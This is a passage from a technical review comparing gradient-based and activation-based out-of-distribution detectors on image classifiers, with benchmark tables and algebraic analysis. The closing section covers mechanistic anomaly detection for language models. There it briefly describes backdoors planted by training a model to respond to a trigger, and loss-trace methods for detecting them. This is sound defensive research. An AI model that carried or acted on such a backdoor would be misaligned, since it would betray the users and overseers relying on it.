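$$2\,\|h\|_1\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

A high score indicates an OOD input, but the two factors often move the score in opposite directions. A familiar image tends to have a confident prediction, which lowers the score, and a long feature vector, which raises it. The two inputs above score 1.11 and 1.98, which is the correct order. If the first input's feature vector were three times as long and its prediction stayed the same, it would score 3.33 and be ranked as less familiar than the second.

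### The experiments and the gradient-free alternative

Igoe and colleagues compared these scores with their separate factors and with new products of such factors. They took published networks for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and used each dataset as OOD data for the networks trained on the other two. They also tested a 101-layer ImageNet network on the four OOD datasets from the GradNorm experiments. The table gives average AUROC, with gradients taken only at the final layer.

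| Score | Needs gradients as defined | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of prediction from uniform | No | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Energy | No | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| L1 norm of feature × energy | No | 89.6% | 87.9% |
| GradNorm | Yes | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | Yes | 92.5% | 69.4% |

On the small datasets, GradNorm did worse than its output factor alone, the distance from uniform. Multiplying by the feature's length lowered performance by 2.9 points on average, although it raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. On ImageNet, multiplying by the feature's length improved results on all four OOD datasets.

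The proposed alternative for ImageNet multiplies the L1 norm of the feature by the energy score. It needs no backward pass and beat GradNorm on all four datasets. But it did slightly worse than GradNorm on the small datasets, so no gradient-free score in the table wins in both settings. Replacing the L1 norm with a norm of order 0.3 raised the ImageNet average to 91.7%. Igoe and colleagues point out that they chose this order using the test data, which makes the comparison unfair.

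Unlike GradNorm, the product of feature length and energy score can rank inputs differently when the same constant is added to every logit, even though the softmax output doesn't change. Suppose one input has a feature length of 3 and an energy score of 4, and another has 2 and 7. Their products are 12 and 14. Adding 5 to every logit raises both energy scores by 5, so the products become 27 and 24 and the ranking reverses. Softmax training alone doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so two networks with identical predictions could rank inputs differently.

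ExGrad's poor result on ImageNet is consistent with the conflict between its two factors. The output factor alone reached an AUROC of 79.9%, and including the length of the feature lowered this to 69.4%. But the conflict can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the output factor, so that both factors are high for ID images, raised the product's AUROC to only 74.8%, still below that of the output factor alone. Igoe and colleagues instead suspect that the large number of classes is the cause.

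These experiments weaken the case for gradient norms, but for the final layer the algebra is stronger evidence than any benchmark. Final-layer GradNorm and ExGrad scores are functions of $h$ and $p$. If one beats another activation-based score, as ExGrad did with house numbers as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, that shows only that one function of $h$ and $p$ works better than another.

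### Replies from later work

Later papers on gradient detectors have only partly answered the critique. Behpour and colleagues compared GradOrth with ExGrad. Seleznova and colleagues do not cite the critique, but they give two reasons for preferring gradients to activations.

One argument for using gradients rather than activations is that NTK alignment occurs more often than neural collapse, the tendency of final-layer features to cluster tightly around their class means late in training. Another is that attackers can craft images whose hidden activations imitate those of in-distribution images, but imitating gradients should be harder because they have many more dimensions.

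Neither reason applies to the final layer, which GradPCA uses by default. With the weights fixed, two images with the same feature $h$ have the same logits and probabilities, and therefore the same final-layer gradient for any quantity computed from the logits. The gradient's extra dimensions therefore don't help detect an image crafted to copy another image's feature.

### GradOrth and GradPCA at the final layer

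GradOrth projects the rows of the same gradient onto a subspace of features with basis $S$, so its score also splits into two factors:

$$\|(p-u)h^{\top}SS^{\top}\| = \|p-u\|_2\,\|S^{\top}h\|_2 .$$

If the subspace contains only the direction $(1,1)$, the two inputs from the GradNorm example score 1.47 and 0.09. GradOrth is therefore an activation-based detector. It differs from a PCA score on features by the factor $\|p-u\|_2$, which measures confidence. A fair test should include the projected feature without that factor.

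The same algebra applies to GradPCA, although Seleznova and colleagues do not carry it out. The result depends on which output the detector differentiates.

**Summed or averaged logits.** Here the gradient is $h$ repeated once per class, and subtracting the global mean leaves $h-\bar h$ in every row, where $\bar h$ is the average of the class-mean features. The centred class means have the same form, with $\mu_k-\bar h$ in every row for class $k$. All lengths are therefore $\sqrt C$ times those of the corresponding features, and the factor cancels in the ratio:

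$$s(x)=\frac{\|P(h-\bar h)\|}{\|h-\bar h\|},$$

where $P$ projects onto the leading principal directions of the class-mean features. Including the biases changes nothing, because their gradient is the same for every input and centring removes it. GradPCA is then exactly PCA on class-mean features.

Suppose a two-class network has class-mean features $(3,1,0)$ and $(1,3,0)$, and a new input has the feature $(2.5,2.4,2)$. After centring, each of the two gradient rows is $(0.5,0.4,2)$. The part of the gradient inside the subspace has length 0.1 and the whole gradient has length 2.97, so the score, which is their ratio, is 0.03. For the centred feature, the corresponding lengths are 0.071 and 2.10, which give the same score.

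The feature version also uses much less memory. The class means for ImageNet take about 8 MB, compared with about 8 GB for the gradient version, which stores a thousand copies of each. The Batch variant becomes ordinary PCA on individual features, which removes the memory problem that restricted it to CIFAR-10.

**The largest logit.** Here the row for the predicted class contains $h$ and the others are zero, so the score still depends only on $h$ and the predicted class, but it is no longer ordinary PCA on features. It has a simple form if the classes are equally large, the network classifies all the images used for the class means correctly, the class-mean features all have length $m$, and the detector keeps all $C-1$ directions. Let $t$ be the length of $h$ along the mean feature of the predicted class. Ignoring biases,

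$$s(x)^2=\frac{(1-1/C)\,t^2}{\|h\|^2-(2tm-m^2)/C}.$$

As the number of classes grows, this approaches $t^2/\|h\|^2$, and the score approaches the cosine of the angle between the feature and the mean feature of the predicted class. For a feature of length $m$ at 60 degrees to that mean, the cosine is 0.50, and the score is 0.47 with ten classes and 0.50 with a thousand.

### Which version of GradPCA produced the published results

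Both versions are activation-based, but they need different baselines. The paper's descriptions of the default output conflict. Appendix C describes a switch that either sums the logits or computes a separate score for each, with no option for the maximum. The README for Seleznova and colleagues' released code does not specify the output. The paper is clearer about the layer, which the appendix calls the "last hidden layer (classifier)". The memory figures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also match the weight matrix that produces the logits.

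The ImageNet results fit the sum or average better than the largest logit. With the largest logit and the conditions above, the centred class means have 999 equal eigenvalues, so the detector would need 900 directions to reach 90% of the eigenvalues' total. Seleznova and colleagues report 132 directions for one network and 221 for the other. Misclassified images and unequal feature lengths would reduce the number, but probably not that far.

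The CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. GradPCA-Vec scores each logit separately. At the classifier layer, each logit's gradient contains $h$ in one row, so all ten scores equal the score for summed logits. But on the pretrained network, the reported FPR95 was 9.8% for GradPCA-Vec and 20.2% for the default. If both runs used the classifier's weights, the default run can't have used summed logits.

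The experiments may have used different settings for different datasets. Printing one gradient from the code would show which setting a given run used, since the sum of the logits gives identical rows and the largest logit gives a single nonzero row.

For the sum, the closest baseline in the paper is Revisited PCA, which also applies PCA to the features entering the classifier. But it uses individual features instead of class means, and its score is different, so a difference between the two results would not isolate an effect of gradients. The paper doesn't include PCA on class-mean features.

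### What deeper layers add

At a layer before the final one, the error signal depends on the input because it has passed back through the later layers. Suppose a layer's outputs pass through two ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and the final output weights these units by 3 and $-1$. The error signal is $(3,-1)$ for an input that activates both units and $(3,0)$ for one that activates only the first. At the final layer with summed logits, by contrast, the error signal is $(1,1,\dots,1)$ for every input.

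In a convolutional layer, the weight gradient is also a sum over positions, $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top}$. Take two positions with activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If their error signals are also $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the gradient is the first matrix below. If the error signals swap places, it is the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average activation and the average error signal are the same in both cases, but the gradients are perpendicular. The gradients depend on which activations occurred with which error signals, and a detector that averages activations over the image loses this information. GradNorm would lose it too, because the two gradients have the same norm.

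Even these gradients contain no information beyond the weights and the activations of all the layers, since backpropagation computes them from nothing else. But no short formula replaces them, so whether they help is an empirical question.

Igoe and colleagues extended seven gradient-norm scores from the final layer to the whole network. This lowered the average AUROC of four scores by up to 2.5 points and raised that of the other three by at most 1.1 points.

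They also designed a score, BatchGrad, that should have worked better with deep gradients if these reveal a need for new features. It adds the loss gradients of one ID training image per class to the gradient of the test input, so that the combined task requires a real mapping from images to classes. But the final-layer version averaged 92.5% and the whole-network version 78.7%.

This gap comes almost entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network version scored 50.5% and 50.2%. On the other four pairings, the two versions were within 2.5 points. The gradients of the added training images do not depend on the test input, and on the CIFAR-10 network they may have been large enough to mask the test input's gradient, so the experiment is weak evidence about deep gradients. Also, none of the norm tests measured the gradients' direction.

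### Layer by layer results for GradPCA

GradOrth did slightly worse when Behpour and colleagues averaged its scores over all layers. GradPCA, which uses the gradient's direction, did better with the right inner layer. Seleznova and colleagues ran it on individual blocks of two CIFAR-10 networks and on smaller units, each with two convolutional layers, in two CIFAR-100 networks. The table compares the default with the best inner block or unit.

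| Network | Default, FPR95 | Default, AUROC | Best inner part | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 20.2% | 96.0% | Block 4 | 10.4% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 only | 36.8% | 92.9% | Block 3 | 19.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 27.9% | 94.0% | Block 3, unit 3 | 15.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 only | 67.8% | 86.0% | Block 4, unit 2 | 61.8% | 87.5% |

These gains are substantial on three of the four networks, but finding the right layer required the OOD test data. On each CIFAR-100 network, only two of the nine units had a higher AUROC than the default. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, the unit right after the best one scored 83.0%, 14 points lower. Early layers can score near chance, as on the network trained only on CIFAR-10, where block 2 scored 54.4% and block 1 scored 44.2%.

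Seleznova and colleagues attribute the pattern to NTK alignment, which earlier studies found to be weak in early layers and often strongest in intermediate ones. They recommend choosing the layer by testing, because the best layer differs between networks and datasets. The ablation doesn't measure alignment in the tested layers, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with class structure. In the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, the first unit of block 3 separated Places images from ID images with an AUROC of 99.98%, but its AUROC was only 91.0% for cropped LSUN images. Both datasets show scenes, so the near-perfect result on Places may reflect sharpness or some other property of the image files.

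Most importantly, the ablation changes both the layer that the detector examines and the kind of gradient it uses when it moves from the classifier to block 3, where the gradients no longer reduce to the feature $h$. The activations of block 3 might detect the same images, so we can't credit the gains to the gradients without testing PCA on those activations.

### A baseline test for any gradient score

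1. Write out the score in full, including the differentiated output, the parameters, the centring and the norm. Print a gradient from the code and check that it has the expected form.
2. For a final-layer score, substitute the error signal times $h^{\top}$ and simplify. Compute the original and simplified scores for a few hundred images. If they agree up to rounding error, the detector is activation-based and can run without the backward pass.
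3. If the simplified score is a product, test each factor alone. This would reveal, for example, whether GradOrth's projection improves on the confidence of the prediction.
4. For an inner layer, run the same algorithm on the activations entering that layer, averaged over positions. Keep the ID images, the class means, the rule for choosing directions and the final ratio the same. Run it again on the averaged error signals.
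5. Choose the layer separately for each version, using OOD datasets that do not appear in the final comparison, and repeat the test on networks trained with different random seeds. If the gradient version still does better than both baselines, the likely reason is that it records which activations and error signals occur together.

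## Measured performance against activation-based detectors

A gradient detector has to catch OOD inputs that a detector using less compute would miss. The detectors most similar to GradPCA apply spectral methods to a network's features instead of its gradients, so comparing them with GradPCA roughly measures what gradients add.

### Spectral detectors that use only activations

The simplest competing detector runs PCA on the features of ID inputs and keeps the principal directions. It scores a new input by its reconstruction error, the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside the span of those directions. Xiaoyuan Guan and others revisited this method in 2023 and found that the angle between a feature vector and its projection often detects OOD inputs better than the reconstruction error does. Seleznova and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for GradPCA's ratio. Guan's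 version uses a regularised reconstruction error and can add the energy score.

Ordinary PCA accepts any feature in the span of the retained directions, even one far from all ID data. CoRP, which Kun Fang and others published in 2024, addresses this with kernel PCA. It rescales each feature to unit length, maps it to a higher-dimensional vector whose inner products approximate a Gaussian kernel, and runs PCA on the results. The Gaussian kernel for two features $a$ and $b$ has the form $e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}$. Because both features have unit length, their similarity falls as the angle between them grows.

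Suppose the ID features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a new input has the feature $(-1,0)$. The ID features span the whole plane, so uncentred PCA leaves no part of the new feature outside their span. With $\gamma=0.5$, the new feature has a kernel similarity of 0.14 to the first ID feature and 0.37 to the second. In the space of the longer vectors, the span of the two ID vectors holds only 14% of the new vector's squared length, so the detector can reject the input. However, performance depends heavily on $\gamma$.

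Neural Collapse Inspired detection (NCI), from Litian Liu and Yao Qin in 2025, uses another aspect of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's centred mean feature to line up with that class's weight vector in the final layer. NCI subtracts the overall mean from a new input's feature vector and projects the result onto the predicted class's weight vector, without computing any eigenvectors. The full version also filters inputs by the length of their feature vectors.

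ActSub, Zöngür and colleagues' method, decomposes the classifier's weight matrix instead of the data. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet turns 2,048 feature entries into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. One more direction raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. ActSub finds these directions, and others with little influence, from the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Zöngür and colleagues call the directions with large singular values decisive and the rest insignificant, and they place the boundary where the two parts of the training features have about the same average length.

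ActSub then scores each part separately. The score for the insignificant part is its average cosine similarity to the most similar examples in a random tenth of the training set. For the decisive part, ActSub applies an activation-shaping method such as ASH and computes the energy score. It then raises one of the two scores to a power tuned on validation data and multiplies them.

PCA and ActSub can select different directions as important. If ID images vary a lot in brightness but the classifier ignores brightness, PCA keeps that direction and ActSub puts it in the insignificant part. The final layer's gradient, $\delta h^{\top}$, contains the whole feature, but the error signal passed to earlier layers, $W^{\top}\delta$, has no component along directions that leave all the logits unchanged.

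### GradPCA against its rivals on six networks

Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA with PCA, CoRP, NCI and other detectors, but not with ActSub. They used two public networks for each ID dataset, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned, and one trained only on the ID data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these were a pretrained ResNetV2-50 and a ResNet-34. For ImageNet, they were a pretrained ResNetV2-101 and a ResNetV2-50.

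The OOD images for CIFAR showed house numbers, textures and, in four datasets, scenes. For ImageNet, they showed textures, plants from iNaturalist and, in two datasets, scenes. The ID test set for ImageNet was ImageNetV2. The table gives average AUROC in percent. "Compressed gradients" means the method of Wu and colleagues with the energy score, and "only" marks networks without pretraining.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10 only | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100 only | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet only |
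|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 96.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| GradOrth | 79.7 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 85.5 | 66.1 | 90.3 |
| Compressed gradients | 93.2 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| GAIA-Z | 73.5 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 88.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| CoRP | 95.4 (doubtful) | 93.7 | 95.4 | 87.7 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| PCA on features | 91.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 87.4 |
| NCI | 96.4 | 95.3 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
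| Nearest neighbours | 99.0 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 43.6 |
| DICE | 34.7 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 91.7 |
| Energy | 78.0 | 90.9 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 67.6 | 83.9 |

GradPCA has the highest average score over the six networks, 90.2%, ahead of CoRP at 88.3% and PCA on features at 87.3%. It is also more consistent than DICE, which has the best score on one network but does far worse than chance on another. GradPCA's lowest score is 82.1%, on the network that was hardest for most detectors.

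Seleznova and colleagues write that GradPCA ranks among the top three methods in virtually every setting, but by AUROC it does so on four of the six networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked fourth with pretraining. Without pretraining, it ranked sixth, behind both versions of GAIA and three activation-based methods. The researchers also report that it ranked first on a pretrained vision transformer for ImageNet.

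CoRP's first entry, for CIFAR-10, is probably a copying error. Its published results for the two pretrained CIFAR networks agree in 11 of 12 figures, which is hardly possible for different networks. The repeated figures look like CIFAR-100 results. With resized LSUN scenes as OOD data, CoRP's FPR95 is 56.0% in both rows, while nearest neighbours had 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and only 9.8% on CIFAR-10. CoRP's lead on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably real, but its true CIFAR-10 result is unknown. Even a perfect CIFAR-10 score would raise its average AUROC only to 89.0%, still below GradPCA's.

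The lead disappears under FPR95, the other standard measure. Averaged over the six networks, FPR95 was 42.6% for both GradPCA and PCA on features, and 43.2% for CoRP. If CoRP really did as well as nearest neighbours on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, its average would be about 40% and it would rank first.

On pretrained ImageNet, GradPCA had the best average AUROC but only the fourth-best FPR95 (66.2%), behind CoRP (56.1%), Mahalanobis (62.0%) and PCA on features (64.4%). GradPCA's advantage came from the scene datasets. On SUN, its AUROC was 78.7% against CoRP's 64.6%, although neither would be useful at the usual threshold, with FPR95 values of 75.2% and 83.8%. On textures, CoRP had an FPR95 of 28.8% and GradPCA 60.7%. CoRP is therefore the better choice on this network for someone who expects unfamiliar textures, despite its lower average AUROC.

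### Does pretraining decide which detector works?

Seleznova and colleagues attribute much of the variation to whether a detector is regularity-based or abnormality-based. Regularity-based detectors, such as nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis, PCA and GradPCA, model where ID inputs lie in some space and reject inputs elsewhere. Energy, ReAct and GAIA are abnormality-based detectors, which look for unusual responses such as low confidence or odd activation patterns.

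They find that pretraining favours the first kind and training from scratch favours the second. This makes sense if a network pretrained on a large, varied collection represents many image properties that the final task doesn't need, so that unfamiliar images can occupy their own region of feature space. Broad training may also make the network respond less erratically to such images, leaving abnormality-based detectors less to detect.

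Pretraining most clearly helped the detectors that measure distances. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis scored higher on the pretrained network for all three ID datasets, while GAIA scored lower on all three. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours from 94.1% to 99.0% but lowered that of the energy score from 90.9% to 78.0%.

Subspace methods fit the pattern less well. On ImageNet, GradPCA scored 8 points lower on the pretrained network, PCA on features 12 points lower and GradOrth 24 points lower. DICE goes against the pattern on CIFAR-100, where it scored 10 points higher with pretraining. Seleznova and colleagues describe the pretrained ImageNet network as harder for all detectors, but their own table has nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis doing much better on it. (One sentence of the paper also recommends regularity-based methods for networks without pretraining,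 the reverse of its findings, and is presumably a slip.)

The three pairs of networks can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks in each pair also differ in depth. The CIFAR pairs compare a 50-layer network with a 34-layer one of an older design, and the ImageNet pair compares a 101-layer network with a 50-layer one. A better test would train the same architecture with and without pretraining, several times each.

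A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may also have already seen many objects and scenes like those in the OOD sets, because ImageNet-21k covers far more categories than the ID datasets. Good detection on such a network shows that the detector can separate these images from the ID data, but it doesn't show how well the detector would handle images unlike anything in pretraining.

The comparison may also favour GradPCA because its developers ran it, though they took some care to limit this bias. They used public networks, gave every method the same settings throughout and left GradPCA untuned. They also chose CoRP's $\gamma$ from three values based on its ImageNet results, which should help CoRP.

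Fixed settings put methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. DICE used the pruning level recommended for ImageNet on every network. ReAct had an AUROC of 21.0% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34. The nearest-neighbour method stored only 10,000 images, about ten per ImageNet class, while GradPCA computed its class means from the full training set. NCI ran without its length filter and reached 77.3% on the ResNetV2-50 here, compared with 95.5% on far OOD data for an ImageNet ResNet-50 in the GROOD experiments. The networks and OOD datasets also differ, so the missing filter may explain only part of the gap.

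### Re-runs of earlier gradient methods

The same experiments also provide an independent test of GradPCA's competitors. The table compares the average FPR95 reported in the original papers with the average from re-runs by Seleznova and colleagues.

| Method and ID data | Original paper | Re-run, ID data only | Re-run, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradOrth, CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 40.4% | 74.0% |
| GradOrth, CIFAR-100 | 33.4% | 68.8% | 31.8% |
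| GradOrth, ImageNet | 18.9% | 35.0% | 95.9% |
| Compressed gradients, ImageNet | 27.9% | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| GAIA-Z, CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 12.8% | 66.3% |
| GAIA-A, ImageNet | 37.4% | 47.8% | 93.7% |

Eleven of the twelve re-runs were worse than the original. The original figures may still be right, because most of the networks differ and GradOrth had no public code, so it had to be reimplemented. GAIA-Z on CIFAR-10 is a closer comparison. Both experiments used a ResNet-34, and the re-run used the original code, but the original network was trained specially for that paper and the re-run used a different one. FPR95 was 3.3% in the original and 12.8% in the re-run.

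GradPCA has had no comparable outside test, and the re-runs are a reason to expect its results to drop on other people's networks.

GradNorm's results on OpenOOD, an independent benchmark, depend strongly on the dataset. On ImageNet, GradNorm was slightly ahead of nearest neighbours on both near and far OOD data. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 54.9% on near and 57.6% on far OOD data, not much better than guessing, while nearest neighbours scored 90.6% and 93.0%. This fits the earlier finding that the gap between ID and OOD gradient norms can change sign from one network to another.

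### How the training recipe changes the ranking

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. All the networks were trained on ImageNet alone to keep OOD images out of training. The training methods included data augmentation, self-supervised learning, training on adversarial images and modern recipes designed for high accuracy. The eight OOD datasets ranged from near-OOD images to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

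An analysis of variance attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of OOD data, 10% to the network alone, 7% to the detector alone, and 21% to the particular combination of detector and network. The combination's share rose to about a third when near-OOD data, on which all detectors perform poorly, was excluded. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, even when both networks have the same architecture and training data.

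Training recipes that improved accuracy often made detection worse. A standard ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of test images correctly and had an FPR95 of 42.1%, averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets. A modern recipe from the TorchVision library raised accuracy to 80.9% and FPR95 to 62.9%. The recipe's techniques include MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

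Krumpl and colleagues traced the decline to the features, which became much shorter and varied less under the TorchVision recipe. The share of near-zero activations also rose more than a hundredfold. ReAct, which clips large activations, depends on a pattern that this recipe removes. Its FPR95 rose from 16.8% on the standard network to 40.5% with MixUp, 58.5% with CutMix and 88.6% with the full recipe.

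SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which compares products of activations within each layer, early to late, with those seen on in-distribution data, was more consistent. Its AUROC on the other networks averaged 1.7 points below its AUROC on the standard network. On four vision transformers, GRAM and nearest neighbours were again more robust than methods that reshape activations.

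GradNorm, the only gradient method in the study, was among the weaker detectors. It performed at or near its best on the standard network. This is expected because its score is proportional to the length of the feature vector, which the modern training recipes shrink.

GradPCA's ratio doesn't change when all centred gradients shrink by the same factor, so it might work better with shorter features. But MixUp and CutMix also train the network on mixtures of classes, which could change the class structure GradPCA relies on. Running GradPCA on these 56 networks would be the most informative next test, particularly alongside PCA on class-mean features.

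The study also separated ID images that the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. Maximum softmax probability distinguished correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC for misclassified images was only 67.7%. The AUROC for nearest neighbours fell less, from 89.1% to 84.0%, and GRAM's was 89.7% for both groups. A detector that relies on confidence therefore confuses difficult ID images with OOD ones. GradOrth may share this weakness, because its final-layer score includes a confidence factor.

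### Speed and memory

How much computing gradients slows detection depends mostly on the number of classes and on how long the network itself takes to run. On the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, GradPCA was almost as fast as the energy score. On the smaller ResNet-34, it processed 2,440 images per second against 5,750 for energy, because the forward pass is faster and the extra work takes up a larger share of the total time. The timings include loading the images, which also makes the difference between methods look smaller.

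The next table compares the methods on the pretrained ImageNet network, which has 2,048 feature entries. Seleznova and colleagues measured the speeds on one graphics card. The memory figures are calculated from the size of what each method must store, using 32-bit numbers.

| Detector | Images per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 458 | none |
| Mahalanobis | 363 | about 25 MB |
| GAIA-A | 303 | none |
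| GradPCA, 568 directions | 103 | about 4.7 GB |
| Nearest neighbours, 10,000 images | 88 | about 82 MB |
| CoRP, 4,096 random features | not measured | up to about 100 MB |
| PCA on features | not measured | up to about 17 MB |

Nearest neighbours is probably slow because of its implementation. Comparing one feature vector with 10,000 stored ones takes about 20 million multiplications, while the network's forward pass takes billions.

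GradPCA's computational load is more fundamental if it stores full gradients. Projecting one gradient of 2.05 million entries onto 568 directions takes about 1.2 billion multiplications. For summed logits at the final layer, GradPCA is equivalent to PCA on class-mean features, which gives the same score with about 1.2 million multiplications. The compressed gradients of Wu and colleagues take longer still, at about 0.7 seconds per image.

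### Which detector to try first

For a pretrained network fine-tuned on a few classes, nearest neighbours is the natural first choice. It had the best AUROC of the standard detectors on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network, needs no labels, and was fairly stable across training recipes. With about a hundred classes, CoRP is also worth trying if there is a way to choose $\gamma$ without using the final test data.

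No detector in these experiments was good enough to rely on alone for a pretrained network with a thousand classes. GradPCA and CoRP are the best candidates, and the choice between them depends on whether the likely OOD inputs resemble scenes or textures. If GradPCA differentiates the sum of the logits, the feature version gives the same scores with much less computation.

On an ImageNet network trained from scratch with a standard recipe, DICE did slightly better than GradPCA and GradOrth and ran more than three times as fast as GradPCA. SCALE is also a good option for such a network. If the recipe included MixUp, CutMix or similar techniques, nearest neighbours or GRAM is a safer first choice than DICE or SCALE.

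For small classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-like images, GAIA-Z had the best results, but it processed only about 490 images per second on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34. NCI, which uses only the forward pass, came within two AUROC points of GAIA-Z on CIFAR-10, and CoRP came within one point on CIFAR-100. GradPCA did better with block 3 than with the final layer on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, so it is a stronger option for such networks when representative OOD examples are available for choosing an inner layer.

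## Language models, backdoors and unusual internal mechanisms

Most of the detectors described so far rely on a short list of classes and one gradient per image. A language model has neither, because it predicts its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model can in principle be treated as a classifier, with each possible next token as a class. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) take this view in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, where they adapt NCI, which subtracts the mean training feature, to flag wrong answers to commonsense questions. That mean is hard to compute for language models because developers often keep their training data secret, and even open collections are too large to average over. Estimating the mean from the task's own training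 set gave an AUROC of 62.8%, slightly below the 63.2% for a baseline that uses only token probabilities. Deriving it from the model's weights, which requires no sample and gives a mean of zero for this model, produced an AUROC of 66.1%.

Class means are also a poor summary of text data. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped the hidden states of 14 language models by the next token. In 13 of them, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance, so the token means captured at most about a fifth. These figures describe activations, but an output-layer gradient contains the activation as a factor, so mean gradients probably miss a lot too. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that neural collapse emerges as language models grow and train for longer, but Abrahao found that the share of variance between broad groups of tokens did not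 change consistently with model size.

Language models' size is also a problem. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional features, so storing a mean gradient with respect to the output matrix for each token would take about 17 TB, compared with 8 GB for ImageNet. Power iteration over all 7 billion parameters would need 28 GB to store each direction.

A reply's gradient is also an average over its tokens, and token gradients can cancel. If two tokens have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$, the average is $(0,1)$, so the larger component of each is lost. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information about individual tokens to detect unfamiliar texts in summarisation and translation. Its example of an OOD input is a cooking recipe given to a model that summarises news. It is much less clear what would count as OOD for a general assistant, which has probably trained on recipes, news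 and code.

In place of the missing classes, *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) groups questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer, then averages the gradients in each group. To make gradients comparable across questions, it differentiates the loss on a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", instead of the model's own answer. A small network then classifies each new question from the cosine similarities between its gradient and these averages, layer by layer.

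Across eleven models, the AUROC was between 78% and 86% for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, and at least 97% for predicting whether the model would answer at all. The method requires labelled examples of the failure in advance, which an OOD detector usually doesn't have.

### Unusual processing instead of unusual inputs

When it is unclear which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, a detector can look for unfamiliar processing instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The diamond usually appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief has tampered with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason,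 and the detector should detect the difference.

OOD detection might accept an ordinary input that the network processes anomalously, and would flag an odd input even if the network processes it normally.

Researchers mostly test the idea on backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by training the model to respond in a chosen way whenever a trigger appears, such as a pattern in an image or a phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Testers know which inputs activate the backdoor, so they can easily score a detector.

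### Correlating losses while the parameters move

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask how closely a model's behaviour on a new input is tied to its behaviour on trusted inputs. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for the new and trusted inputs, small changes to its parameters should raise or lower the losses on both together.

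1. Collect inputs on which the model is known to work normally, and split them into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. For every reference and test input, treat the model's own output as the correct label. This avoids the need for true labels.
3. Starting from the trained parameters, take many small random steps. Each step combines random noise, a gradient step that lowers the loss on the sampling set, and a pull back towards the starting point.
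4. After each step, record the loss on every reference and test input. Each input ends up with a list of losses, called its loss trace.
5. Compute the correlation between the test input's trace and each reference trace, then average. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

For image classifiers, averaging within each class and keeping the highest class average works better, because a normal cat image only has to resemble other cat images. The experiments used 2,000 steps for images and 1,000 for language models, although about 250 were enough in a test on CIFAR-10.

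The sampling procedure comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find the training examples that influence a prediction. It also works token by token. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle" were strongly correlated, as were those on "3" and "three".

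### How loss traces relate to gradients

The method never computes a test input's gradient, but its score approximates a comparison of gradients. By the Laplace approximation behind the inverse-curvature score, two inputs with loss gradients $g$ and $g'$ have losses whose covariance is

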